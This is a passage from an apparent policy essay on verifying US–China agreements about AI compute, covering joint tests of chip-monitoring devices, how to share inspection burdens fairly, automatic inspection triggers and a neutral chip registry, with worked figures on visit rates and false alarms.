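In the joint tests that Daley recommends, the two sides would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to try, disclose who pays for the work, let independent teams repeat it, and publish how uncertain the results are. A panel that both sides trust could keep the details of successful evasion secret and release only its conclusions.

This remedy is relatively cheap and does not require a treaty. It would help most with the fears about spying and futility, because those depend on facts that nobody has yet established. The main weakness of the earlier practice inspections was that the visitors were friendly. An AI trial could avoid this by having a Chinese team try to extract a planted secret through an American monitoring device, and an American team try the same with a Chinese one. If neither succeeded after several months, that would be much better evidence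 than another practice visit among allies.

Commercial interests could still distort the test results. Six companies that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments endorsed the Chip Security Act in June 2026, according to an NBC News report summarised in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*. They presumably know the technology well, but they also stand to gain customers. Chip makers who call the technology infeasible have the opposite interest. That is a good reason not to let either group run the tests alone.

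### Equal burdens

The United States and Britain helped settle the centrifuge dispute by accepting the same inspections as their competitors. An equivalent rule for AI would cover every data centre above a certain size, including American ones. The US government could begin by extending Nvidia's location checks to American neoclouds. This would catch few smugglers, but foreign companies would have less reason to see the checks as a handicap.

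Negotiators would have to decide whether "equal" means the same number of visits to each country or the same chance of a visit at each site. Suppose one country has 80 large data centres, the other has 20, and inspectors can make 20 visits a year. If each country receives 10 visits, inspectors will reach each site about once every eight years in the first country and every two years in the second. If inspectors choose sites at random from the combined list, they will reach each site about once every five years, but the first country will receive about 16 visits a year and the second only about 4. Random selection is better for verification because it makes cheating equally risky at every site, but an equal split may be easier to get through the legislature of the country with more sites.

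### Automatic triggers

Leklem and Maheshwari propose that unusual readings trigger inspections automatically. Nobody would then have to reveal an intelligence source or quarrel with a powerful country to start one, and a visit would cast less suspicion on the host.

The trigger for an inspection has to be reliable enough for hosts to tolerate. If a system checked 200 data centres once a week and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each time, it would cause about 104 needless inspections a year. Requiring alarms from two independent sensors, each with the same error rate, would cut that to about one. But if each sensor caught a real violation 90 per cent of the time, both would catch it only 81 per cent of the time. The reduction in false alarms also depends on the sensors failing for different reasons, and a power cut might set off both.

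Governments would probably argue about the settings that trigger inspections rather than about each inspection. A country that expected to be inspected would ask for a high threshold, and one that distrusted its rival would ask for a low one, but they would at least have this argument before anyone was under suspicion. A council could still stop an inspection by a large majority, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no vote would be needed to start one. A host could still keep inspectors out, but its refusal would break an agreed procedure and would be harder to present as a reply to a hostile accusation.

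### Narrow rules first

The parties could start with rules that need little access, such as declaring large data centres and counting the chips in them. Harack, Trager and colleagues think that states could already verify some agreements to share knowledge about AI risks or to pool resources, but that verifying rules on what data centres compute would take years of preparation. This suggests using each step to test the equipment for the next. The first steps would expose no weights, code or customer data, though they would reveal how many chips each side has.

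Narrow agreements leave a lot out, as the naval treaties did. An agreement that covered only large training runs could push developers towards smaller runs or towards using more computation when a model answers questions. Leklem and Maheshwari note that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision. A treaty that needed ratification each time would soon be out of date. The parties could instead let a technical committee adjust the thresholds within limits their legislatures had approved.

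A registry also needs a neutral owner from the start. Fleet Intelligence may become the largest record of where AI chips are, but it is an American company's product and its records serve American export audits. China would have little reason to accept those records as neutral or to add its own chips to them. If the two governments wanted a shared registry, they would probably have to build a separate one, with data that neither side could use to enforce its export laws.
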